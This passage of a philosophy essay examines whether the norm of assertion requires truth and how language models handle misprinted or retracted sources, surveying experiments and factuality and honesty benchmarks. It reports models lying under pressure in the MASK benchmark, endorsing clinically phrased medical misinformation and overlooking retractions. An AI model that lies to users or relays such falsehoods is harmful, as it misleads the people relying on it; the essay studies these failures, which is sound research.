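In *The test of truth*, Turri tested whether the norm of assertion is factive, which nobody had yet done experimentally. He concluded that people overwhelmingly treat it as factive. A later paper, *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), uses a story about Maria, who keeps a highly reliable but imperfect inventory of her watches. Someone asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and she finds one listed in the inventory. Some participants read that the inventory was right and others that it was wrong. They all then rated, from 1 to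 7, how far they agreed that Maria "should say" she has the watch in her collection.

Participants also rated the statement's truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Their ratings of its truth best predicted whether they thought Maria should make the statement. Turri takes this as evidence that "should say" expresses a standard specific to assertion, and that the standard requires truth.

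Turri found a similar pattern for beliefs and decisions. Participants read about Mario, a personnel manager who has to make an appointment with the immigration office if his company employs someone called Rosanna Winchester. He checks an extremely accurate staff list and finds her name. The vast majority said that Mario should believe she works there and should make the appointment when they read that the list was right about her, but only a very small minority said so when they read that it was wrong.

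These results are less surprising if participants were judging what is best given the facts. A reader who knows that Rosanna Winchester doesn't work there can see that the appointment would waste several hours. Smith's directions on Tuesday likewise look wrong only to someone who knows about the water main.

In *Should I say that?*, Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) provide direct evidence that the wording misleads people. They found that most people take a statement about what someone "should say" to be about what is in that person's interest rather than whether the assertion would be proper. When they took steps to prompt the intended reading, people's judgements "consistently and overwhelmingly" fitted norms that permit some false assertions.

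This criticism also weakens the case of Mallory and the avocados, because Turri asked there too what she "should say". A manager rarely benefits from telling an employee something the manager doesn't know, so participants could disapprove without having any rule of assertion in mind. Turri's ratings of folly and rationality partly answer the criticism, since a participant thinking about Maria's interests might use those ratings to express that. But the experiment varied whether the inventory was right, and a false statement in Maria's story is also bad for her, so it is hard to separate the effect of falsity from the effect of harm to her interests with ratings alone.

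A researcher could ask at least three questions about the librarian who repeats the misprint, and they are not equivalent:

- "Should she say 1931?" A participant who knows the real date has an obvious reason to answer no.
- "Is it permissible for her to say 1931?" This sets a lower bar, since there are many things we may say without its being true that we should say them.
- "Did she break a rule?" This sounds like an accusation, so a participant may answer no to defend her.

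Reuter and Brössel argue from experiments in *No Knowledge Required* (2018) that the norm of assertion requires justified belief but not truth or knowledge. Markus Kneer's comparison of the United States, Germany and Japan also counts against a norm that requires truth. Turri's reply to Reuter and Brössel, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, reports a failed replication and disputes their claim to have tested stories "almost identical" to his. Turri also found that whether people judge an assertion to be justified depends on whether it is true.

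That last finding is hard to reconcile with the justification norm, under which a misprint and a correct entry are supposed to count equally. In Mario's case too, participants overwhelmingly called his evidence very good when the list was right, but very few did when it was wrong, although he read the same entry in the same list. Turri concludes that philosophers who think good evidence can be equally good for a falsehood hold an idiosyncratic view. Another possible explanation is hindsight. People who learn that the list was wrong about Rosanna Winchester may start to doubt that it was so accurate in the first place. Lowering their estimate of the list's reliability would be compatible with the philosophers' view.

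### Denying that a blameless person broke a rule

Asking people directly whether a speaker broke a rule, instead of using the word "should", is also an unreliable way to test the norm, as Turri and Blouw show in *Excuse Validation*. Most of their seven experiments with American adults were about people who break a rule through no fault of their own. Doreen, for example, wants to obey the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Her speedometer shows 55, but a mechanic has tampered with it and she is driving at 60.

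In the first experiment, 153 participants each read one of five such stories and had to answer questions about its facts correctly. For Doreen's story, these included the speed limit and how fast she was going. As one would expect, 92 percent said that the person in their story should not be criticised. But only half agreed that the person had acted incorrectly in any sense. For Doreen, the figure was 45 percent.

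Turri and Blouw call this tendency excuse validation, in which people deny that someone broke a rule because they don't think the person deserves blame. It nearly disappears when the question lets them mention the excuse.

| What the researchers asked | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sense in which the action was incorrect? | 153 | 50% said yes |
| Did the person break the rules? | 150 | 56% said yes |
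| Which is the better description: "unintentionally broke the rules" or "did not break the rules"? | 58 | 91% chose "unintentionally broke" |
| Which descriptions apply? Then, separately: did the person break the rules? | 58 | 97% ticked "unintentionally broke"; 83% then said yes |

In another of their stories, Andrew, a technician on a ship, looks up which signal to send during an exercise. A misprint in his copy of the rule manual gives the wrong signal, and he sends it. Only 45 percent of 71 participants said that he broke the rules, and it made no significant difference whether the mistake started a war or only meant that someone had to update a database. When the researchers then asked whether he "unintentionally" broke the rules, 75 percent said yes. The most common pair of answers, from 29 people, was contradictory. They said that Andrew did not break the rules, but also that he unintentionally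 broke them.

People are generally willing to say that someone broke a rule. In a control experiment, 95 participants read a bare description of a chess player who took 45 seconds over a move when the limit was 30. All but two said that he broke the rules, including those who read that someone had "tricked" him about the limit. Only a detailed story about the trick made people deny that he broke them.

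Turri and Blouw suggest that "He broke the rules" often works as an indirect accusation, so participants who answer no mean something like "I'm not going to blame him." This explains why adding "unintentionally" helps, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. In the first experiment, participants had already avoided making an unfair accusation by saying that the person should not be criticised, but half of them then denied that anything was incorrect.

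Turri, in *Excuse Validation: A Cross-cultural Study*, later tested 329 Korean and American adults with stories about driving, baking and a board game. 47 percent said that the person broke the rule, 69 percent said that the person unintentionally broke it, and 17 percent said that the person was to blame. Koreans and Americans gave similar answers. Almost a third of participants denied even an unintentional violation, which the indirect accusation doesn't explain. Turri speculates that some people have absorbed the rule "punish rule-breakers" so deeply that they can't admit that a blameless person broke a rule.

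### Did the speaker break a rule?

One of the five stories in the first experiment is about an assertion and closely resembles the bridge case. Robert buys what he thinks is an 1804 silver dollar, but the dealer has altered the date on a 1904 coin. Robert tells his dinner guests, "There is an 1804 US silver dollar in this display." Of the participants who read this story, 53 percent said there was a sense in which it was incorrect for him to say so, and the rest said there wasn't.

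Critics of the knowledge norm could say that the second group is right, because Robert had good grounds and broke no rule. Turri and Blouw reply that about as many people denied that Doreen acted incorrectly, even though she was plainly speeding, so the denials about Robert may be excuse validation too. Turri also treats excuse validation as evidence that reasonable false assertions are forbidden, not merely bad, because as far as anyone knows it happens only when someone does something forbidden.

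That argument is circular. Doreen's story mentions a speed limit, and participants had to acknowledge that she exceeded it, whereas Robert's story mentions no rule about what one may say to dinner guests. So we know that people are mistaken if they deny that Doreen did anything incorrect, but we can't know this in Robert's case without already knowing the norm of assertion. "Incorrect" can also simply mean "false", so some participants who answered yes about Robert may have meant only that the coin was not from 1804.

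So the same tendency to excuse people could explain the evidence on both sides. It could produce the intuition that Robert did nothing wrong, which critics cite, and it could make his case look like Doreen's, as Turri's argument requires. It can't easily explain the results about Maria. She had not yet said anything for participants to excuse, and a wish to defend her would have made them more favourable to her statement, not less.

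The best evidence for a factive norm in these experiments comes from the last row of the table. Half of the stories in that row were about Robert, and 97 percent of the people who read his story ticked "unintentionally broke the rules", the same percentage as for a baker who broke the written rules of a contest. If people thought good grounds were enough for a proper assertion, they should have said he broke no rule.

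However, the question implied that there were rules to break. The word "unintentionally" may also have led people to think of any accident that wasn't Robert's fault. Turri and Blouw did not include a story in which a careful person has bad luck without breaking a rule, such as a driver who keeps to the speed limit and skids on ice. We therefore can't tell how many people would say such a driver "unintentionally broke the rules".

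A better experiment would put the librarian in three libraries. The first has a written rule that staff may give a date only if it is correct. The second lets them give any date they find in an approved reference work, unless they have reason to doubt it. The third has no written rule. In each library she reads the misprint and says 1931, and participants answer "Did she say something that she wasn't allowed to say?"

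She breaks the rule in the first library and follows it in the second. Suppose that 55 percent of participants say yes about the first library and 5 percent about the second. Since yes is clearly the correct answer for the first, excuse validation would account for most of the 45 percent who don't say yes. If about 55 percent also say yes about the library with no written rule, people are probably applying a norm that requires truth and then excusing her. If only about 5 percent do, people probably think good grounds are enough. The researchers could repeat the experiment with "unintentionally" in the question, which should raise the percentage who say yes about the first library but not the second.

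### Blaming a machine for a false statement

Turri and Blouw's stories are all about people, and their explanation depends on participants not wanting to accuse someone unfairly. Participants might be less reluctant to accuse a language model. If so, they should be more willing to say that it broke a written rule when it copied a misprint, and their answers about a model that no written rule covers would be easier to interpret than their answers about Robert.

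Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández found that people judge Moore's sentences from machines much as they judge them from humans, but people can find a sentence odd without blaming anyone for it.

To find out whom people blame for the 1931 answer, researchers would have to ask separately about the model, its developer, the operator and the publisher of the reference work. Participants who are asked only about the model could blame it because they have no one else to blame. If participants don't blame the model, they may think either that it has an excuse or that it is exempt from blame altogether. Researchers could distinguish these views with a second story in which the model ignores a correction notice, because only the exemption would still apply.

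### What language models expect speakers to say

In the second half of their study of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues tested 12 language models to find out which norm of assertion the models attribute to a speaker called Robin. The researchers described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed and whether she was asserting anything. For each situation, a model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. In the gate example, these were "The side gate is closed", its denial, "I don't know whether the side gate is closed" and "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

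The researchers turned the ratings into judgements about which sentences the model considered possible for Robin. They then compared these judgements with what four candidate rules would let her say:

- She may say anything that is true.
- She may say anything true, except that when she is reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking, truth doesn't restrict her.
- The same exception applies, but when she asserts something, her evidence must justify it.
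- The same exception applies, but when she asserts something, she must believe it.

Each rule's score was the proportion of cases in which it agreed with the model, counting only the 24 combinations of situation and sentence on which the rules differed.

In one of these situations, Robin has checked a glass skywalk and has good evidence that it is safe, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. The rule about evidence lets her say that it is safe and forbids her to say that it isn't. The rule about belief does the reverse. Nearly all the models, with or without reasoning, answered that she could say the skywalk isn't safe. Across all the situations, the answers of eight of the 12 models (the Qwen and Gemma models and Claude Haiku 5.5) agreed best with the rule about belief. When the four K2 models reasoned first, their answers agreed equally well with both rules.

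So most of the models treat belief as enough for a speaker to assert something, even when the belief is false and goes against her evidence. This gives only limited support to a belief norm, because the models rated how likely Robin was to say something, not whether she should. Defenders of the knowledge norm also expect frightened people to say that skywalks are dangerous, but think they shouldn't say it.

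The researchers didn't include the knowledge norm among their candidates. It would have done badly in the skywalk case, since Robin can't know that a safe skywalk is unsafe. None of the situations involved a well-sourced falsehood. In the closest one, Robin reads the truth on a sign, but a glance suggests the opposite and she finds the glance more convincing. She therefore has some evidence against her belief, unlike a reader of the misprint.

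The models also failed to apply their own expectations consistently. Many ruled out Robin saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." But when the researchers gave the same models that sentence and asked what situation Robin was likely in, the models treated the skywalk case as a real possibility. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. In 1,741 reasoning traces, the researchers found no step from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she may assert. If the models have a norm of assertion for other speakers, they don't seem to derive their verdicts from it.

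The experiment tests how models interpret a speaker, so it doesn't show how they would answer themselves. A model might expect Robin to trust her own belief over her evidence and still copy 1931 from a reference work when it would have answered 1913 without it. To find out whether a model does this, an evaluator has to give it the document and look at its answer.

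## When relaying a reliable source is careless

A good source doesn't excuse every use of it. A librarian who reads out a date while a correction slip lies on the page has been careless, and so has one who trusts an excellent cookery book about when a bridge opened. Heil and Boult tie excuses to the skilled use of a source, but they leave open what the skill includes. For someone who relays a claim, the excuse seems to rest on four premises:

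1. The source is reliable on this kind of claim.
2. The speaker had no available defeater.
3. The speaker skipped no cheap check.
4. The wording fits what is at stake.

If the claim is false even though all four are true, the speaker had bad luck, but if one of the four is false, she could have done better. Philosophers who think good grounds are enough for proper assertion need a similar list to say when grounds are good enough.

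### A correction notice and a conflicting memory

Suppose the model retrieves the 1931 entry together with a notice that corrects the year to 1913. The first premise still holds, since one misprint hardly affects the record of a reference work. The second fails because the notice is a defeater. Even a notice only about this edition's many typesetting errors would have been a defeater, since it would be a reason to distrust the entry, though not to believe any other date. The third premise fails too, because reading the rest of the retrieved text takes almost no effort.

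If the model leaves out the notice, saying "According to the reference work, the bridge opened in 1931" misleads the user about as badly as stating the date flatly, even though it describes the entry correctly.

Deference against the model's own answer is harder to judge. Here the model says 1931 because of the entry and would have said 1913 without it. Whether its own answer counts as a defeater depends on how good its memory is. Suppose the reference work is right about 99.9 percent of dates, the model is right about 80 percent without a document, and their errors are independent. They will then disagree about a fifth of the time, nearly always because the model is wrong. When they disagree, the chance that the reference work is wrong is roughly

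0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 200.

So the model should defer, though the risk of error is now five times what it was before the disagreement, which is a reason to check a second source if one is available. But if the source is right 85 percent of the time and the model's memory 95 percent, the source is wrong in about 78 percent of their disagreements, and copying it would be careless.

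A person who remembers 1913 notices the conflict when she reads 1931. The model may never produce 1913 in the conversation if it would have given that answer only without the document. It is doubtful that such an answer is an available defeater. An operator can make it available by running the question with and without the document and comparing the results. The check takes fairly little effort, and an operator who skips it in a field where the documents are poor has less of an excuse.

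In medicine, relaying even a reliable source may be careless. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts assess answers to 200 questions from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved passages. The passages came from reputable sources, including PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks, but the experts judged only 22 percent of them relevant. The models cited irrelevant passages nearly twice as often as relevant ones, and their answers were up to 6 percent less factually accurate with retrieval.

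Most of those passages were presumably true, so this was a different failure from copying a misprint. It means the first premise should require the source to be relevant to the question as well as reliable. *When Helpfulness Backfires* comes closer to a case of deferring despite knowing better. It found that models don't reliably resist requests to write medical misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to spot the flaw in the request. But those models deferred to a user's instructions rather than to a reference work.

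### Reliable about what?

Suppose a news outlet publishes 1,000 reports, 100 of which are first reports on breaking events. If 15 of the first reports and 5 of the other 900 are wrong, the outlet is right in 98 percent of all its reports but in only 85 percent of its first reports. Despite the outlet's overall record, a model that relays a first report runs a 15 percent risk of saying something false, about 27 times the risk of relaying one of the other reports.

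Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different success rates. The 85 percent figure seems to be the right one here because the model can use the date and wording to identify this as a first report, and first reports are wrong more often.

By the same reasoning, we should judge the outlet by a narrower class of reports whenever one is available. For example, it may be right in only 70 percent of its first reports of casualty numbers. But a class can be too narrow, and four past reports are poor evidence of how reliable the outlet is. The narrowest class contains only the report in question, so its success rate is 100 percent if the report is true and 0 percent if it is false. By that standard, every false report comes from an unreliable source, and nobody who relays one has an excuse.

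A workable rule is to use the narrowest class of claims that the speaker could recognise before learning whether the claim was true, provided that it contains a decent number of past cases. People can still disagree about what a speaker could recognise. Suppose the reference work gets 99.9 percent of its dates right, but only 97 percent of its dates for minor bridges, because nobody double-checks those. A librarian who has seen several such errors should go by the 97 percent. One who couldn't have found out about them can reasonably go by the overall record, and the publisher should have known better.

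The rule also doesn't settle how reliable a source has to be. A source that is right 85 percent of the time seems too unreliable to support the flat statement that a fire killed twelve people. It is good enough for "Early reports say that twelve people died", unless someone is about to phone the families. So cautious wording can make up for a mediocre source, although it couldn't make up for the missing correction notice.

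### Negligent falsehoods

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard of care under which AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, defined as statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They preferred this standard to a ban on saying what the system doesn't believe, because it is unclear what beliefs a system has, and because a developer could satisfy such a ban by building a system that believes convenient falsehoods. A ban on all falsehoods would be unfair, since a system can't always tell what is false.

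To apply the standard, evaluators would first judge how likely the statement is to be false, using everything now known, including facts discovered after the system made it. They would then ask whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. They would find the copied misprint false at the first stage but not negligent at the second. According to a footnote in *Truthful AI*, a statement based on an outside source is not negligent if there were good reasons to believe the source. Ignoring the correction notice or inventing 1931 would be negligent.

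The standard is more lenient than the knowledge norm towards both bad and good luck. It excuses a careful speaker who says something false, and it also excuses a model that invents a year and happens to give the correct one, 1913, because evaluators who know the date won't find a falsehood.

Evans and colleagues think a statement that is more than 50 percent likely to be true may still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than is warranted. They also warn that a rule rewarding caveats might lead systems to attach one to everything. This would irritate users, who could no longer tell from the caveats which claims are shaky.

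Evans and colleagues suggest judging what an AI system could feasibly have recognised by comparing it with other systems in the same situation. They don't want the standard to depend on the particular system's abilities, because companies would then have a reason to deploy weak ones. For example, if a sales system claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light when it blocks only one type, and nearly every similar system would have said something more accurate, the claim was negligent. The comparison fails if all the systems make the same mistake, and evaluators might then have to build their own system to compare with.

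They also hold a system responsible for information it could easily access, and would plausibly hold a developer responsible for information the developer should have given it. Blame for the wrong bridge date therefore depends largely on where the correction was.

| Where the correction is | Who was careless? |
|---|---|
| In the retrieved text | The fault lies in how the model handled the text |
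| One search away, and the model can search | The fault lies in the model's failure to search, if the stakes justified a search |
| One search away, but the model has no search tool | The developer or operator, if the model's job called for one |
| In a newspaper archive that nobody has consulted | Nobody |

To apply the whole standard, evaluators would need a benchmark of comparable systems with the same information. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on how models treat sources don't provide one, though they measure parts of negligence, such as whether a model detects a retraction or gives more weight to a better source. The standard has also become more demanding, because Evans and colleagues tied it to what contemporary systems can do. They were writing about systems like GPT-3, and a falsehood is harder to excuse when the system can search the web.

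### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts an article, it withdraws its backing, usually with a public notice, so retractions are a good test of whether models find the corrections they should. A retraction doesn't prove that the findings are false. An outside researcher suggests in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* that the information in a paper retracted for plagiarism might still be valid. But a reader can no longer rely on the journal's checks, so the notice is a defeater until she knows the reason for it.

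*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025) tested ChatGPT 4o-mini on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The model was asked to assess the quality of each article 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 gave relatively high scores. beSpacific describes a smaller test in which a team asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Five answers referenced retracted papers, and only three advised caution.

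A model that has learned of a retraction might not mention it unless asked. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore asked three models directly whether 161 well-known articles had been retracted, giving them each article's title and abstract. Journals had retracted all of the articles before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no web access. GPT OSS 120B classified 82 percent of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84 percent, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88 percent. Their explanations were often only that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction.

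The models did much better when they were shown the warning. Three articles in a comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the models recognised these as retracted in eight out of nine attempts. Three articles is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that models usually can't recall a retraction notice from memory, even though they can use one that appears in the text.

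Reading an article more closely is no substitute for seeing the notice. Thelwall also asked the models whether published articles contained clear errors of method. Depending on the journal and the model, they said yes for between 58 and almost 100 percent of the articles on which they gave a verdict. A model that reports errors in nearly every article can't use those verdicts to pick out the ones that deserve suspicion.

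These results make it hard to judge negligence by comparing models. All three models missed the retraction for 125 of the 161 articles, so most of an offline model's mistakes would look excusable if evaluators compared it only with other offline models. But Thelwall points out that the web versions of such models can search for retractions. Compared with those, an offline research assistant that presents a retracted finding as sound looks careless, and the fault lies with whoever gave it that work without a search tool.

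### Reliability or the look of it?

A model might give more weight to a hospital note than to a social media post because hospital notes are more often right, or because they sound more official. In ordinary use, the more official-sounding source is usually also the more reliable one. To tell which reason explains the model's behavior, an evaluator has to find cases where the more official-sounding source is not the more reliable one.

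Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that some claims came from social media and that the researchers created others by inserting one false recommendation into a real hospital discharge note. According to Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*, the models failed to challenge about 9 percent of the false claims in casual language and about 46 percent of those in clinical language. Some models endorsed advice to drink cold milk every day for bleeding in the oesophagus.

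The gap is large, but it isn't clear that all of it is a fault. Discharge notes are better evidence than forum posts, and a careful reader would also be slower to challenge a discharge note. The notes and posts came from separate collections, so their claims may not have been equally absurd. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that most fallacious arguments for a false claim made the models less likely to accept it, but appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments made them more likely to. This finding is more worrying, because an appeal to authority is easy to add to any claim, true or false.

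Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the source from the content more cleanly. They invented people, buildings and organisations, and gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. They then measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Because the details were invented, the models couldn't answer from memory. All 13 ranked the types of source consistently, and the overall ranking put government bodies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and accounts with more followers.

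This could still be a sensible response to reliability, since a civil registry is probably a better guide to a birthday than a stranger online. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all the models came to prefer it to the government's table. The repeated table added no evidence, because it came from the same user, yet it shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Listing a second social media user above a single copy of the table shifted it by only about 6 points. A second user is some evidence, so a reader who cared about reliability would have given it more weight than the repetition.

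Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Most models also rarely chose the option "Can't be answered", even though they couldn't settle the conflict from the tables alone. The models had only 3 to 72 billion parameters and had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so a larger model that reasons might detect the duplicate.

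Newer systems have different problems. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered study in which GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of short political arguments. One argument based on national security scored 0.64 when Loi attributed it to College Republicans and 0.36 when he attributed the same text to the anti-war group CODEPINK. For an argument based on civil rights, the same two names made a difference of only 0.02. Loi suggests that the model marks an argument down when it doesn't fit what the supposed source would be expected to say.

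Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources, because who makes a claim is evidence when nobody can check it directly, as with a date in a reference work. But when an argument is given in full, its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. A model that doesn't distinguish these cases may trust the right reference work and still lack the competence that an excuse requires.

The experiments suggest that models respond to signs that usually go with reliability, even when those signs are misleading. People do this too. Researchers could test whether a model can do better by showing it the past record of two sources, one official-looking but often wrong and the other plain but nearly always right, and then giving it conflicting claims from them about the bridge.

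### Errors learned in training

Often the model has no document to relay and answers 1931 because of something in its training data. The user can't find out what that text was, even by asking the model. It may have been the misprinted reference work or a joke page.

Losing track of a source isn't careless in itself. Most people can't say where they learned that the French Revolution began in 1789, and nobody thinks this should stop them from saying it. But we usually assume they learned it from teachers and books, and would have given less credit to a stranger. We have less assurance that training a model favors reliable sources in this way. Evans and colleagues note that GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, which appears in many sources, all of them unreliable. A model can absorb both a misprint from a fine reference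 work and a popular superstition, and its answer may sound the same in either case.

It therefore seems better not to call such an error well-sourced, even if it started in a good book. The evaluator can treat the model's memory as the source and apply the four premises to it by asking how often the model is right about the opening dates of minor bridges when it has no document, whether it could have looked the date up, and whether it sounded more certain than its record warrants. A model with an excellent memory for such dates may have an excuse for a rare mistake, but one that is right 60 percent of the time should say it is unsure.

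The second premise is hard to apply because the defeater may also be in the training data. The models in Thelwall's 2026 study had probably been trained on reports of the retractions, though they missed most of them. All three recognised the same 14 articles, a far greater overlap than chance would predict, so some of the corrections had affected the models. The rest resemble a correction slip that a librarian read years ago and has forgotten. We might forgive her for forgetting it, but not for advising a surgeon without checking again.

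Another disadvantage of taking in testimony through training is that later corrections may not reach the model. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes the effects of past corrections, which a model can inherit from its training text, from a live route by which a new error can reach the system and change its output. Once training ends, a model with no search tool or other outside input has no such route. If the reference work corrects its entry the following week, a librarian who checks it again will find the new date, but the model will still give 1931.

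### One error and a million answers

A popular model may repeat the misprint to a million people, while a librarian who repeats it misleads one visitor, so it seems the model should take more care.

Relying on one model instead of many librarians need not mislead more people on average, but it can make a mistake harder to notice. If 1,000 visitors each ask a different librarian for the date, and each librarian uses a different reference work with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, then on average one visitor leaves with the wrong year. If all 1,000 ask one model that relies on one such work, the average is still one, but either everyone gets the right year or everyone gets the wrong one. A visitor misled by a librarian will soon meet people who contradict him, whereas visitors misled by the model will confirm each other's mistake when they compare notes.

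Private conversations make the mistake harder to catch. When a newspaper prints a wrong date, every reader sees the same words, and one historian who writes in can get the date corrected for everyone. If she corrects a chatbot in her own conversation, the next user may still get the wrong answer.

Scale also changes which checks count as cheap. Paying someone £5 to confirm the date would be a lot for one casual question. Spread over a million answers, it comes to a two-thousandth of a penny each, and skipping the check would be hard to justify.

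However, a model can't easily take the extra care within one conversation, where it has no information about how many other people have asked. The developer and the operator know roughly how many people use the system, and they can choose the sources, pass on corrections and look into complaints, so the greater duty seems to fall on them. Checking every entry by hand would be absurd, since most questions about minor bridges will come up only a handful of times. But the way a system handles correction notices affects every answer it gives from the reference work, including answers to questions that few people ask.

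## How existing evaluations score a well-sourced falsehood

Whether a model was careless depends on how it treated its source, but few evaluations measure that. Most compare the model's answer with an answer key, with what the model believes, or with a document supplied alongside the question. These comparisons give different results for the copied misprint.

### Comparing the answer with a key

A short-answer factuality test has questions whose answers are names, dates or numbers, and it checks each reply against a key. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in late 2024 with 4,326 questions, quickly became the standard test. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut it to 1,000 questions but kept its scoring. An automatic grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The final score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage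 of attempted questions answered correctly.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about when bridges were built. It gets 90 dates right and copies a misprint from a good source for each of the other ten. It is correct on 90 percent of all the questions and 90 percent of those it attempted, so it scores 90 percent. It would get the same score if it had made up the ten wrong years, or if the 90 correct ones had been lucky guesses. If it had declined to answer the ten questions it got wrong, it would have scored 2 × 0.9 × 1 ÷ (0.9 + 1), or about 95 percent. The scoring therefore favours declining to answer over giving a false answer, but gives no credit for relying on a good source.

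Evaluators who report only accuracy encourage models to guess, because a lucky guess gains a point and a wrong guess isn't penalized. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own closed-book test, FACTS Parametric. OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9 percent of the questions and answered 57.0 percent correctly. GPT-5 declined 13.3 percent and answered 55.7 percent correctly, so it looks slightly worse on accuracy alone. But GPT-5 was right on 64.3 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2 percent for o3.

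In these tests the model answers from memory, so it has no document to relay. FACTS Search is closer to the bridge case. It gives every model the same web search tool for 1,884 questions, and a grader who sees only the question, the model's final answer and the answer key checks whether the answer matches the key. If the search returned the misprinted entry and the model repeated it, the grader would mark the answer incorrect without knowing where the model found the date.

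### Comparing the answer with the model's belief

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed honesty tests measure how much a model knows. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. They count an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to deceive and answers related questions consistently.

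Their benchmark, MASK, has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For each example, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, and record what it states.
2. They remove the pressure and ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions.
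3. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition. A reply such as "some people say" counts as giving no clear value.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief. If they differ, the model lied. If the model was evasive under pressure, or has no consistent belief, the program records this separately and does not count a lie.
5. The program compares the belief with the true value to measure accuracy.

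A model that believes the misprint and repeats it is therefore honest but inaccurate, because it states the year it believes, 1931, when the true year is 1913. If it believed 1931 but said 1913 to please someone, it would be lying by this definition, even though 1913 is correct.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Among ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0 percent.

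MASK's main honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a model can score well while making up answers. Suppose a model has no idea when the bridge opened and gives a different year each time someone asks. It has no consistent belief to contradict, so MASK counts no lie. In the full results, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of lying of any model listed, at 13.1 percent. But it was explicitly honest in only 13.9 percent of examples, and its accuracy was 23 percent. Ren and his co-authors recognise this problem and repeat their analysis without the examples in which a model had no belief. The link between computing power and dishonesty then weakens but doesn't disappear.

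### What if a document changes the model's mind?

MASK does not test the case where a model defers to a document over its own answer. Its design rules exclude prompts that might change the model's beliefs, such as ones that claim new evidence or present a well-researched thesis. This is because MASK compares the model's statement with the belief it reports when researchers ask for it, and the comparison makes sense only if the model believes the same thing both times.

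An evaluator who ignored the rule could get either verdict on the bridge answer. If she left the misprinted entry out of the belief prompts, the model would answer 1913 there, and she would record a lie. If she included it, the model would answer 1931 there too and count as honest. In both cases, the model would give the user the same answer and reach it in the same way.

Including the entry both times seems fairer, because the relevant belief is the one the model holds when it speaks. But the evaluator would then count almost any faithful copying as honest, even by a model that shows in other ways that it doubts the date.

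One part of MASK assumes that the model believes the information it is given. In the "situation-provided facts" examples, a system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK doesn't elicit a belief in these examples, because the facts are already in the prompt. That is sensible when a company tells its sales assistant about a product defect. Applied to the misprint, the same approach would score the 1931 answer as honest, and would apparently score a model as lying if it rejected the entry and gave the true year from memory.

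A follow-up question might help. After GPT-4o answered, Ren and colleagues tried to take it out of its assigned role and asked whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6 percent of the cases that MASK had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. In the bridge case, such a question could distinguish a model that stands by 1931 from one that immediately says it thinks the entry is wrong. However, a model might disown the date only because the question suggests it should.

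Making a model more honest in MASK's sense wouldn't necessarily make it repeat fewer misprints. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) shifted models' internal activity in a direction that distinguishes honest from dishonest responses, most strongly around the middle layers. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's MASK honesty score from 20.8 to 38.0 percent. The technique could help if a model says 1931 while believing the correct date, 1913. But if the model believes the misprint, reporting its belief more faithfully still produces 1931.

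### Comparing the answer with the document

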